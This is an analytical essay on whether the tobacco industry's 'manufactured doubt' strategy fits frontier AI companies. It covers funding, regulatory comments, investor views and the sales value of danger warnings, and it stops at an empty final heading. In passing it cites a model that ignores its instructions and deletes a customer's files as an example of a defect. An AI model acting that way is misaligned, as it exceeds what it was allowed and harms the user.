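# Where the history of manufactured doubt does not fit frontier AI companies

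## What was manufactured doubt, and what does an industry need in order to practise it?

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an industry to make the evidence of a product's harm look weaker than it is, in order to delay or prevent regulation and lawsuits. American cigarette makers ran the best-known campaign from the 1950s onwards, and historians have since described similar ones by the makers of lead, asbestos, pesticides, sugar and fossil fuels. Critics now want to add frontier AI companies to the list. These are the firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others reply that the comparison doesn't fit, since cigarette executives said their product was safe while the heads of several AI companies say in public that theirs could be catastrophic. Judging this dispute requires knowing what the cigarette makers did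 and which of their methods were effective.

### The tobacco campaign

On 14 December 1953, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, had organised the meeting, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. PBS's *A Council of War* reports that two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer and the executives feared for their industry's survival. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, meeting with it the same day or the next (accounts differ). According to the firm's files from that year, the one problem was "confidence, and how to establish it".

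Hill & Knowlton suggested how to establish it in a memo of 24 December, which the Los Angeles Times (1994) later printed. The firm proposed asking why lung cancer had risen most among men when smoking had risen most among women, and what the smoking habits of long-lived public leaders were. These questions were reasonable enough that a scientist could work on them in good faith for years, and the matter would look open in the meantime.

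On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at some 43 million Americans, according to court papers reproduced in the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*. The companies said that they believed their products were not injurious to health and that there was no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. They promised to pay for research and to cooperate with public health officials.

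The research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. It started with a budget of $1.2 million and 23 Hill & Knowlton employees, and its offices were in the Empire State Building, one floor below the firm's own. Clarence Cook Little, who chaired its scientific board, testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke and sponsored no epidemiology, the study of disease patterns in populations. In a 1989 survey of its grantees, only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. Much of the work may have been good science on other subjects. The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the whole programme depended on financial ties between the industry and university scientists.

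The famous line "Doubt is our product" was written by an unknown author in a nine-page 1969 paper titled "Smoking and Health Proposal". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces the paper to the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Trinity College's *Fake News* gives the rest of the thought, that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and the way to establish a controversy. Papers filed a few pages later have a quite different, aggrieved tone, and their aim is to expose "the greatest libel and slander ever perpetrated against any product".

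An anonymous memo is weak evidence of what a whole industry intended. Better evidence comes from Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group. In 1972 he wrote to the institute's president that the strategy for nearly twenty years had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

By 2007 the tobacco companies faced dozens of lawsuits from sick smokers and needed a different story. The historian Robert Proctor complained, in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), that they now claimed everyone had always known smoking was bad for you. After using doubt to keep regulators away, the companies were using this claim to shift the blame to smokers.

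### How the method travelled

The tobacco industry borrowed from other industries as well as influencing them, although it is usually credited with inventing the method. Brandt correctly says that a number of industries followed the tobacco approach. But the sugar industry had set up its own research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee began work, and in 1954 the committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reports that in the 1930s the silica industry was already funding a journal that agreed to publish the industry's own abstracts. It also reports that when tobacco companies drew up rules for criticising studies of second-hand smoke, they started from guidelines by the Chemical Manufacturers Association.

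So manufactured doubt is probably better understood as a shared set of methods that people and firms carried from one client to the next. Hill & Knowlton went on to work for the chemical industry on dioxin, a toxic by-product of industrial processes, and arranged more than 400 media interviews in five months. A consulting firm that had worked extensively for tobacco companies re-analysed a study linking the metal beryllium to lung cancer. After the firm changed some parameters, the excess of cancers was no longer statistically significant, meaning that the usual test could no longer rule out chance. The beryllium industry used the new analysis against the original study.

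The lead industry worked closer to government. In the 1960s the head of its trade association told a congressional subcommittee that lead posed no public health hazard in America, after the association had suppressed research that did not support this. Two of the association's employees were prominent members of a national committee on toxic dusts, where they campaigned for looser workplace limits on lead. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) also includes asbestos companies among the industries that obscured a harm, in their case mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. By the 2000s this work had become a trade called "product defense". According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, its specialists dissect every study their clients dislike, on mercury, benzene, chromium and a long list of pesticides.

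The overlap on climate extended to individual scientists. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed a handful of scientists, including prominent physicists, who disputed the evidence on a series of hazards, from tobacco smoke to global warming. Several had built their careers on Cold War weapons research, and some ran the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. Goldberg and Vandenberg, who draw on the book, describe an Institute report that blamed the sun for rising temperatures and left out the graphs that suggested otherwise. The White House received it warmly. Disputing the evidence was useful to oil and coal companies, whatever these scientists believed. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised his clients that voters saw no scientific consensus on warming and would change their views if they came to think the science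 was settled.

### Four parts that depend on each other

Four things recur in these cases: an interest in having a harm denied, private knowledge of the harm, means of spreading doubt, and delay.

A financial interest supplies both the motive and the budget. Expert witnesses, conferences, ghostwriters and public relations firms all cost money, and Goldberg and Vandenberg call financial power an essential component of manufactured doubt. All the groups they studied had it and profited from the result. A chapter from the European Environment Agency notes that public health groups seldom have the resources for campaigns on this scale. The company must also gain when people think the harm is unproven. If customers or investors paid more for a product because they believed it was dangerous, the company would have much less reason to spend money on doubt.

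A company can judge much better which research to avoid if it already knows that its product is harmful. Legg and colleagues describe two examples from the tobacco industry. When experiments on rats at Philip Morris produced unwelcome results about nicotine addiction, the company ordered the scientist to close his laboratory and kill the animals. Lawyers advised British American Tobacco against doing research in countries such as Canada and Germany, where plaintiffs might obtain the results.

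Still, knowledge of the harm is the part least connected to the rest. Saying "the evidence is inconclusive" creates as much doubt in an audience when the speaker believes it as when the speaker doesn't. A tobacco industry lawyer later recalled that many officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to collapse. If so, their sincerity did not make the Frank Statement less effective. Knowledge makes the campaign more skilful, and makes it a fraud rather than a mistake, but much of the delay would have happened without it.

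Funded science, front groups with neutral names, friendly experts and calls for more research are the visible part of manufactured doubt. These methods work because science is never certain, so critics can always point to real flaws in a study. They also need distance from the company, because journalists and officials pass on claims from a professor or an institute far more readily than claims from a cigarette maker, often without knowing who paid for them.

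The tobacco industry campaigned for a rule that sounds like ordinary rigour, under which regulators would disregard any relative risk below 2. Relative risk is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. For second-hand smoke, it is roughly 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. At a relative risk of 1.2, the smoke causes one in six lung cancers among exposed people (0.2 out of 1.2), and regulators would have had to ignore those cases however many good studies agreed. Companies have also demanded animal studies when only the human data showed cancer, and human data when only the animal studies did.

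Voluntary promises are also among the means. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company shows that the companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments were ineffective. The companies promoted the agreements anyway, to prevent binding rules and keep their access to ministers.

A company pays for doubt to delay regulation and defeat in court. Each year of delay is another year of sales, and some of the proceeds can pay for more doubt. Delay also protects what the company privately knows, because internal files tend to stay closed until a court opens them. The tobacco companies gained a long delay. Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco*, a short blog history, traces it from the British study of 1950 that linked smoking to lung cancer, through the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, to the 1998 settlement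 in which the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Doubt was the way to delay that suited cigarette makers, and an industry with another way would need less doubt.

### The published lists of tactics

Several groups of researchers have tried to list the tactics. In *Corporate Manipulation of Research* (2010), White and Bero studied five industries: tobacco, pharmaceuticals, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic) and the trades whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They worked mostly from documents disclosed in lawsuits, and sorted the material into six categories: funding research, publishing it, suppressing it, distorting public discourse, setting standards and disseminating favourable results.

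Goldberg and Vandenberg started from the tobacco papers, wrote down every deceptive tactic they could find, and then went through four more cases, widening the list as they went. The other cases were the coal industry and black lung disease, the sugar industry, the herbicide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with its associates. They ended with 28 tactics, five of which all five groups used:

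- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable people to defend the industry's position
- misrepresenting data
- using hyperbolic or absolutist language, such as "junk science"
- influencing government agencies and laws

Six more tactics, including suppressing incriminating information and posing as a defender of health or truth, appear in four of the five cases.

The largest list is that of Legg and colleagues. They collected 68 texts through database searches, bibliographies, web alerts and experts' recommendations, and coded them line by line, using White and Bero's six categories as a start. They found eight sectors at work, from alcohol to gambling, and arranged what these did into 5 broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific ones. Tobacco companies used all 19 of the narrower strategies, chemical companies 18, fossil fuel companies 17 and gambling companies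 10. Seven of the 19 occur in every sector, among them funding "safe" research, suppressing unfavourable results, attacking unfavourable science and paying outsiders to carry the message. (On two of the broad strategies the paper contradicts itself. In the text all eight sectors reshape the rules for using science in policy and only five manufacture trust in the industry; in the table it is the other way round.)

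The lists agree on a core finding that, in industry after industry, companies attack the studies they dislike and get respected outsiders to speak for them. It is less clear how strong this evidence is. The lists share many cases, and Legg and colleagues built on White and Bero, so these are not three independent findings. Goldberg and Vandenberg also chose cases that others had already documented well. None of the three teams tested its list on industries whose products turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell from this work how often an innocent company would match five or ten items.

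I would expect the number to be well above zero. Goldberg and Vandenberg more or less concede this when they say that some of the 28 tactics have honest uses, and that public health campaigners also exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disinformation Playbook*, another list of this sort, warns that most companies don't engage in disinformation. Finding an AI company's conduct on one of these lists is little more than a reason to look further.

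### What the internal documents added

The companies' own documents proved what people had suspected. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that served Brown & Williamson, stole a batch of them. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* recounts that they reached Congress, and that an unknown sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" delivered them to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran a series of papers on the documents, opening with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

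Readers could now compare private and public statements. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 his employer signed the Frank Statement. In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, wrote that much of the company's data on smoke remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or patentable material. A year later the company assured an elementary school teacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

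The public half of each pair could pass for scientific caution if the private half were unknown. The documents therefore matter more than any list of tactics, because they can show whether doubt was manufactured or honest. Goldberg and Vandenberg say that legal discovery, in which courts make the parties to a lawsuit hand over their files, was essential to all five of their cases. The 1998 settlement dissolved three of the tobacco industry's research and lobbying bodies, and a federal court later found a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public", as quoted in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*.

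Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, point out that companies were forced to hand over these internal files, and that some employees wrote their memos with future lawsuits in mind. Industry lawyers ran seminars on "caution in writing". A reassuring memo may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, and a missing memo proves little.

The tobacco record is now open to researchers. UCSF set up its Industry Documents Library in 2002 to hold papers from the tobacco litigation, and has since added files from the opioid, drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries. Akselrad and Proctor put the whole collection at about 150 million pages. Columbia University and the City University of New York run a separate archive on toxic substances, ToxicDocs. The UCSF library added its fossil fuel collection only in June 2019, according to DeSmog's *UCSF Adds Fossil Fuels To Industry Documents Library*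 (2019). Researchers can use the archives to trace what Exxon knew about the climate and when, and a search for "Exxon" in the tobacco files alone gave DeSmog 19,000 hits. Critics of AI companies have no archive on this scale, so their claims about what those companies privately know rest on much less evidence.

### Four claimed differences and three tests

People who reject the tobacco comparison usually point to at least one of four differences. AI companies advertise the power and danger of their systems, while cigarette makers denied that their products were dangerous. The worst harms feared from AI are forecasts, whereas smokers were already dying of lung cancer in 1953. Safety researchers work inside the AI companies and publish some of their findings. Many of the companies' staff believe the warnings they give.

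Any two industries differ in countless ways, so pointing to a difference settles nothing by itself. Three tests help to sort them:

1. Is the difference real?
2. Was it absent from the historical cases?
3. Does it remove something the doubt strategy needs?

A difference has to pass all three tests to invalidate the comparison. If cigarette or oil companies shared the feature and manufactured doubt anyway, the feature does not prevent it. If the interest, the knowledge, the means and the delay all remain, companies can still use the strategy, perhaps with other tactics. The answer may also depend on the harm, because a company might have a strong interest in denying one danger of its product and none in denying another.

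An industry can manufacture doubt without a popular product, so the asbestos companies can fairly be compared with tobacco. Millions of adults chose cigarettes for pleasure, while nobody felt any loyalty to pipe insulation. Cigarettes were legal, but so was asbestos for most of the period. Asbestos companies had sales to protect and a disease to obscure, and they gained from every year that regulators waited. The makers of lead, beryllium and vinyl chloride had no devoted public either, and they fought the evidence in much the same way. Popularity gave the cigarette makers some extra arguments, about smokers' rights and personal choice, but an asbestos company could still hire an expert to say that the evidence was inconclusive.

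## Who compares AI companies with tobacco companies, and what evidence do they give?

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, made the comparison in 2018, before ChatGPT was released. He warned that companies might one day use scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) the way cigarette makers had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Others have since made the comparison, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. Academics have tried to support it with data, and lawyers have modelled lawsuits on tobacco litigation. It has also appeared in a policy report for California and in a television interview with the head of an AI company.

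### A warning from 2018

Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the question, from politicised scepticism, which is doubt that someone voices in public to achieve something else, such as keeping regulators away. One statement can serve both purposes, and a lobbyist can make use of a sincere sceptic. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

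He expected companies to politicise the question only if regulation threatened their profits, and in 2018 nobody knew how profitable advanced AI would be. He thought shareholders might push for a doubt campaign, but the founders of Facebook and Google's parent company held most of the votes and could refuse. He found mixed evidence in a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, who mostly shared the views of American liberals but opposed government regulation.

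Baum thought such a campaign, if it came, could work even better than the tobacco industry's. The people who know most about the risk are also building the technology, as if tobacco growers had been the leading experts on lung cancer. Many computer scientists already doubted superintelligence because earlier grand predictions about AI had failed and the field had lost its funding as a result. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it, and the doubt might never be resolved. Some of the companies also own the platforms where people get their news.

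At the time he found only hints of politicised doubt. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google had expressed scepticism, but no one was paying for advertisements. Only two of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many fields) dismissed the risks.

Paid campaigns have since begun, but with a different message. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Zuckerberg have put tens of millions of dollars into political campaigning for "industry-friendly policies". They also mention Meta's advertisements saying that data centres help farm towns in Iowa and New Mexico. These campaigns don't require anyone to deny that superintelligence would be dangerous, and the heads of several AI companies now say that it could be. Baum had also noted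 that companies might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

### Money for universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked at the money that technology companies give to universities. Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris quietly sought European scientists without tobacco ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. From the literature on tobacco they took four goals of such spending, and they looked for a modern counterpart to each:

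- to look socially responsible
- to influence the events and decisions of the universities
- to influence what individual scientists study
- to find academics who will support the company's position

Some of the paired examples are closely matched. Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Google sponsored and planned a conference to shift the debate about competition law, and invited a token critic for balance. Schmidt cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding.

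Other comparisons are loose. For example, Abdalla and Abdalla liken Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress to the Frank Statement, but Zuckerberg said that Facebook had not done enough to prevent harm. Whatever his motives, he was conceding harm, which the cigarette companies disputed.

The closest parallel to the tobacco record comes from Google. According to internal documents that Reuters reported in 2020, the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. This is mild compared with closing a laboratory and killing the rats, but Google was still managing what its own researchers published about the effects of its products.

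To measure the funding ties, Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They classified professors who published too little about their funding as unknown.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, of known cases | Funded, of all |
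|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

Abdalla and Abdalla write that 58% of AI ethics faculty look to these companies for money. That percentage covers only the 33 people whose funding they could establish. Another 16 people's funding was unknown, so the true share could be anything from 39% to 71%. When they also counted graduate fellowships, internships and any past job at one of the companies, the figure was 32 out of 33.

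The ties are common, but the table gives little sign that companies single out potential critics, since they funded people who write about AI ethics at the same rate as AI researchers in general. The most likely explanation is that technology companies fund a lot of AI research because they want the results and the graduates, and that ethics researchers in computer science departments receive funding along with their colleagues. The tobacco committee chose what to fund more deliberately, and its lawyers turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking.

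Money can influence people even when nobody intends it to. Researchers in other fields have found a funding effect, in which industry-funded work tends to reach conclusions that suit the funder, with or without dishonesty. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect the same in AI, but they say outright that they cannot prove any intent to manipulate. They only counted the funding, and to find a funding effect they would have had to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, so he would count as tied to industry under their own wider definition, though this doesn't seem to have softened the paper.

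Abdalla and Abdalla say openly that they chose tobacco both because it has a rich literature and because it provokes a gut reaction. Academics who had seen no problem with technology money engaged more critically once they saw the comparison with cigarettes. I'm wary of the second reason, since the reaction would be just as strong if the comparison were wrong. Abdalla and Abdalla also call the analogy imperfect. They note that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a smoker's death is much easier to point to than an algorithm's effect on a democracy.

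### Tactics counted in the news

Birhane and colleagues studied regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. They listed 27 mechanisms that companies use to bring it about, then looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

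The team drew 25 of its 100 articles at random from a collection, also of 100, that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 are Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A news summary, TUN's *Study*, describes all 100 articles as coverage of these events, but the team selected only the Reuters stories that way. Two team members read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same ones for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on, which left 249 instances.

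Because initial agreement was so low, the counts depend heavily on those discussions. They also depend on where the articles came from. Lobbying appears in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters stories, and officials moving between government and industry appear in 24% and 5% respectively. People who worry about capture share articles about it, so the Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary coverage. Its 75 stories contained 170 instances, though 11 of the stories had none.

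Strictly speaking, only two of the mechanisms on the list create doubt about harm: hiding or minimising risks, and publishing studies that lack scientific rigour. Another five could help to spread doubt or silence people who contradict it: funding research, sponsoring events, running public campaigns, posing as a guardian of ethics, and retaliating against whistleblowers or regulators. The other 20 are mostly things that industries do whether or not their product is dangerous, such as lobbying, making donations, meeting officials in private and setting technical standards. The list also includes hyping a technology, which is closer to the opposite of doubt.

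Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the most common category was evasion of the law, mainly the laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. A company that ignores copyright may be doing serious wrong, but it isn't disputing anyone's evidence. Among the arguments that the team recorded, "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. All three are about the drawbacks of regulation, so a company can make them without disputing the evidence that its product is risky. If these arguments are enough to delay regulation, AI companies have less need to create doubt than cigarette makers had.

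The study's method also partly explains the resemblance to tobacco. Birhane and colleagues drew on earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies to develop their list, so they were likely to find tactics that those industries had used. Like the earlier lists, theirs has no comparison industry, and articles about farm subsidies or airline rules would presumably describe plenty of lobbying too. The team calls the study descriptive and says it cannot show whether any tactic changed a regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond what a descriptive study can support.

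Interviews give a similar picture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy how companies influence it in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine "information management", which is probably the closest of these to manufactured doubt. These are the experts' impressions, which may well be right, but the interviews can't confirm them.

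### What companies tell regulators

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before deciding. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to test a more specific worry, information capture, in which rich companies submit so much technical material that they gain control over the regulator's decisions. If this were happening with AI, business comments should be full of evidence.

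The team collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After removing short comments and near-duplicates, they had 2,664. They used language models to extract the citations and help classify them, then compared types of commenter while controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than any other group except individuals. In the team's model, a comment of typical length has about 4 citations if it comes from a business, 7 if from a trade association, and 9 to 10 if from a university or a civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent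 them.

They had also expected businesses to lean on their own research, because an earlier study of the food industry's submissions to public health consultations had found this. But AI businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite themselves. Out of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for over half of all self-citations, and these included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. For this reason Tran and colleagues decline to call industry as a whole a source of information capture. They place the risk with a small set of organisations that keep submitting their own evidence. (Their discussion section also claims that businesses refer to their own research most often, which their own figures contradict. Self-citations made up 16% of the research that businesses cited and 40% of the research that universities cited. Businesses do stand out in citing their own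 preprints, papers that have not been through peer review.)

This is evidence against the idea that AI companies send regulators large amounts of favorable research under their own names, but it is weaker evidence against manufactured doubt. Tran and colleagues counted citations without examining what commenters used them for, so a source cited to attack a rule counts the same as one cited to support it. A company can also argue, without citing anything, that there is too little evidence to justify a rule. Stephen Casper and colleagues suspect that demands for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, and Tran and colleagues note that such demands fit badly with comments that offer so little evidence.

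The bigger problem is that the study sorts commenters by the organisation they belong to, not by who funds them. A professor with a grant from Google would count as a university commenter, and a think tank that lives on company donations could count as civil society. Industry money is common among AI professors, so some company-funded evidence is probably in the categories that look independent.

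### A government report and a chief executive

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) made official use of the comparison, drawing lessons for frontier AI from the tobacco and energy industries. It cites Brandt's history of the tobacco campaign along with work on transparency reports and mandatory reporting of AI incidents. This use of the comparison requires much less evidence. Cigarette and oil companies knew things about their products that the public didn't, and AI companies also know more about their systems than outsiders do. That is a good reason to require disclosure, even if every AI company is honest.

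Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the comparison to explain why his company talks about the dangers of AI. In November 2025 he told CBS that AI companies that kept quiet about the risks would be repeating what the cigarette and opioid companies had done. On this view, those companies did wrong by staying silent, and an AI company can avoid doing the same by talking about the risks.

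Cigarette makers said a lot about cancer, but what they said was misleading. Describing them as silent flatters an AI company that already talks about risks. Talking about risks doesn't by itself distinguish an AI company from a tobacco company. The difference depends on whether the company describes each harm accurately, including harms that could lead to lawsuits or costly rules this year.

### How much of the template the evidence covers

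The critics have good evidence about one of the four parts of manufactured doubt, the means. AI companies and their investors have put money into universities and politics, and at least one company has managed the tone of its scientists' papers. The companies plausibly have an interest in creating doubt about any harm that could lead to expensive regulation or lawsuits, but nobody in this literature has examined that interest harm by harm. There is very little evidence of delay, because neither Birhane and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues could tell whether the companies' efforts had changed any rule.

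Internal files settled the tobacco case by contradicting what the companies said in public. None of these studies includes such a file from an AI company, and this is the largest gap in their evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla come nearest with the Google documents, but an instruction to sound positive doesn't show that the company knew of a particular harm and denied it. The evidence shows that AI companies have the means to run a doubt campaign and already work hard to influence regulation, but it does not yet show that they are running such a campaign.

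## Do AI companies gain commercially from saying their products are dangerous?

Cigarette makers paid to create doubt about the dangers of smoking because frightened smokers might quit. An AI company might instead attract customers and investors by describing its product as dangerous. Several critics accuse AI companies of issuing warnings for this purpose. If they are right, this is one of the better arguments against the tobacco comparison, because a company that profits from advertising a danger has no reason to create doubt about it.

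### Why danger might sell

Many of the harms people fear from AI require the same skills as the work people pay for. A program that can break into a bank's systems through an unknown software flaw can also find that flaw for the bank's engineers to repair. A system that could run a cyberattack for days without help could presumably run a long software project too. A buyer who believes a warning about such attacks therefore also learns that the system can plan, write code and work alone, whereas a smoker who heard about lung cancer in 1953 learned nothing good about cigarettes.

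Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning about AI can be sincere and still help sell it. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that AI companies need investors to believe they own the most powerful technology ever made, and that a technology that could cause human extinction sounds powerful. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks the warnings help the sale whether or not anyone intends them to, so his argument doesn't depend on what Coxon or Amodei privately believes.

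Serazio's own research fits less well with the idea that fear sells AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In some of them, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter or helps with a eulogy. If fear sold AI to everybody, companies would presumably use it in some of the commercials they show to households. Their warnings instead appear mostly in essays and interviews that investors, officials and journalists read. Danger may therefore appeal to some buyers and put off others.

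In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport angrily criticises *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on AI systems that help to build their successors. He calls this style of publicity "doom trolling", and imagines Ford warning in a glossy report that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, then adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. Memorandum's *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Contradiction* (2026) dates Anthropic's report to 4 June 2026, three days after the company announced that it had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had been publishing warnings for years, so one was likely to fall close to any important date.

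Danger helps a seller only when it comes from an ability the buyer wants. The Ford comparison leaves out this possibility, which might make warnings profitable for an AI company. A truck that catches fire is a worse truck, and Ford would lose sales by saying so, as a cigarette maker would by saying its cigarettes were dangerous. Some AI dangers are also just defects. A model that could help a skilled attacker is at least skilled, but a model that ignores its instructions and deletes a customer's files is a bad tool, however clever it is.

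Newport also argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe them, they are exploiting the anxiety of millions of people to enrich shareholders. He mocks the usual reply, that less cautious rivals would keep building anyway, but doesn't show that it is wrong. In a later post, *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, he guesses that the heads of the labs hold a near-religious belief in superintelligence. Such a belief is hard to reconcile with a purely cynical sales pitch.

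### A worked example

Even if danger sells, a warning may also bring regulation, and a company has to weigh one effect against the other. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a public warning makes a company's technology look more capable, and that this adds 10% to the company's value. Suppose also that the warning raises the probability of strict regulation by q, and that this regulation would cost the company 40% of its value. Then:

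expected change in value = 10% − (q × 40%)

The warning is profitable as long as q is below 25%, because at 25% the loss, a quarter of 40%, equals the 10% gain. A cigarette maker gains nothing from looking dangerous, so the 10% would be zero in its case.

| Added probability of regulation (q) | AI company | Cigarette maker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +8% | −2% |
| 15% | +4% | −6% |
| 25% | 0% | −10% |
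| 40% | −6% | −16% |

The cigarette maker loses at every value of q above zero, even before any smoker quits.

In this example, an AI company can come to benefit from doubt about the danger, as the cigarette maker does, even if no one at the company changes their mind about the danger. While regulation is unlikely, the company gains from warning people. Once a warning would add more than 25% to the probability of strict rules, it loses the company money, and reassuring people would be more profitable. A company that warned freely in 2023 might therefore have good commercial reasons to stop when legislators begin to listen.

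A warning adds to a company's commercial risk only if it makes a damaging response more likely. If former employees, rival firms and scientists are already warning the public, one more warning changes little, so the company risks little by making it. The benefit and the harm can also fall on different companies. When one company says that AI in general is dangerously powerful, every AI company looks more capable, but officials may punish the company that spoke.

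### What investors said

Coxon's resignation came shortly before Anthropic's expected initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Axios asked people in finance whether the talk of extinction bothered them (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). "No," said Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were more interested in how fast revenue was growing. He also welcomed the attention: "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," the presentations in which a company pitches its shares.

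Axios also described another way AI companies could profit from the danger of their products. If AI is a serious threat, businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, and spending that was optional becomes compulsory. A hospital that fears AI-assisted hackers, for example, may buy an AI defence system even if the technology doesn't impress it.

Other investors expected a backlash. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said that opinions were "all over the map", and that some people thought the doom talk might lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried much more about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity. His example was CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after it sent out a faulty software update. No buyer could mistake that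 kind of danger for a useful skill.

Four people chosen by a reporter are not a representative sample of the market, and they disagree. Only Singh's remarks suggest that warnings help, while Sarma's answer suggests that investors ignore them.

Investors have a financial reason to ignore extinction. A shareholder who sells Anthropic's shares to avoid it gains nothing if it happens, because whatever the shareholder bought instead will also be worthless. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, similarly argues that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Tobacco shareholders, by contrast, lost money when sick smokers sued the companies, while the rest of the stock market carried on. An AI company can therefore talk about extinction without frightening its investors much, whereas admitting that smoking causes cancer would have cost a tobacco company's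 investors money.

### What Anthropic told investors

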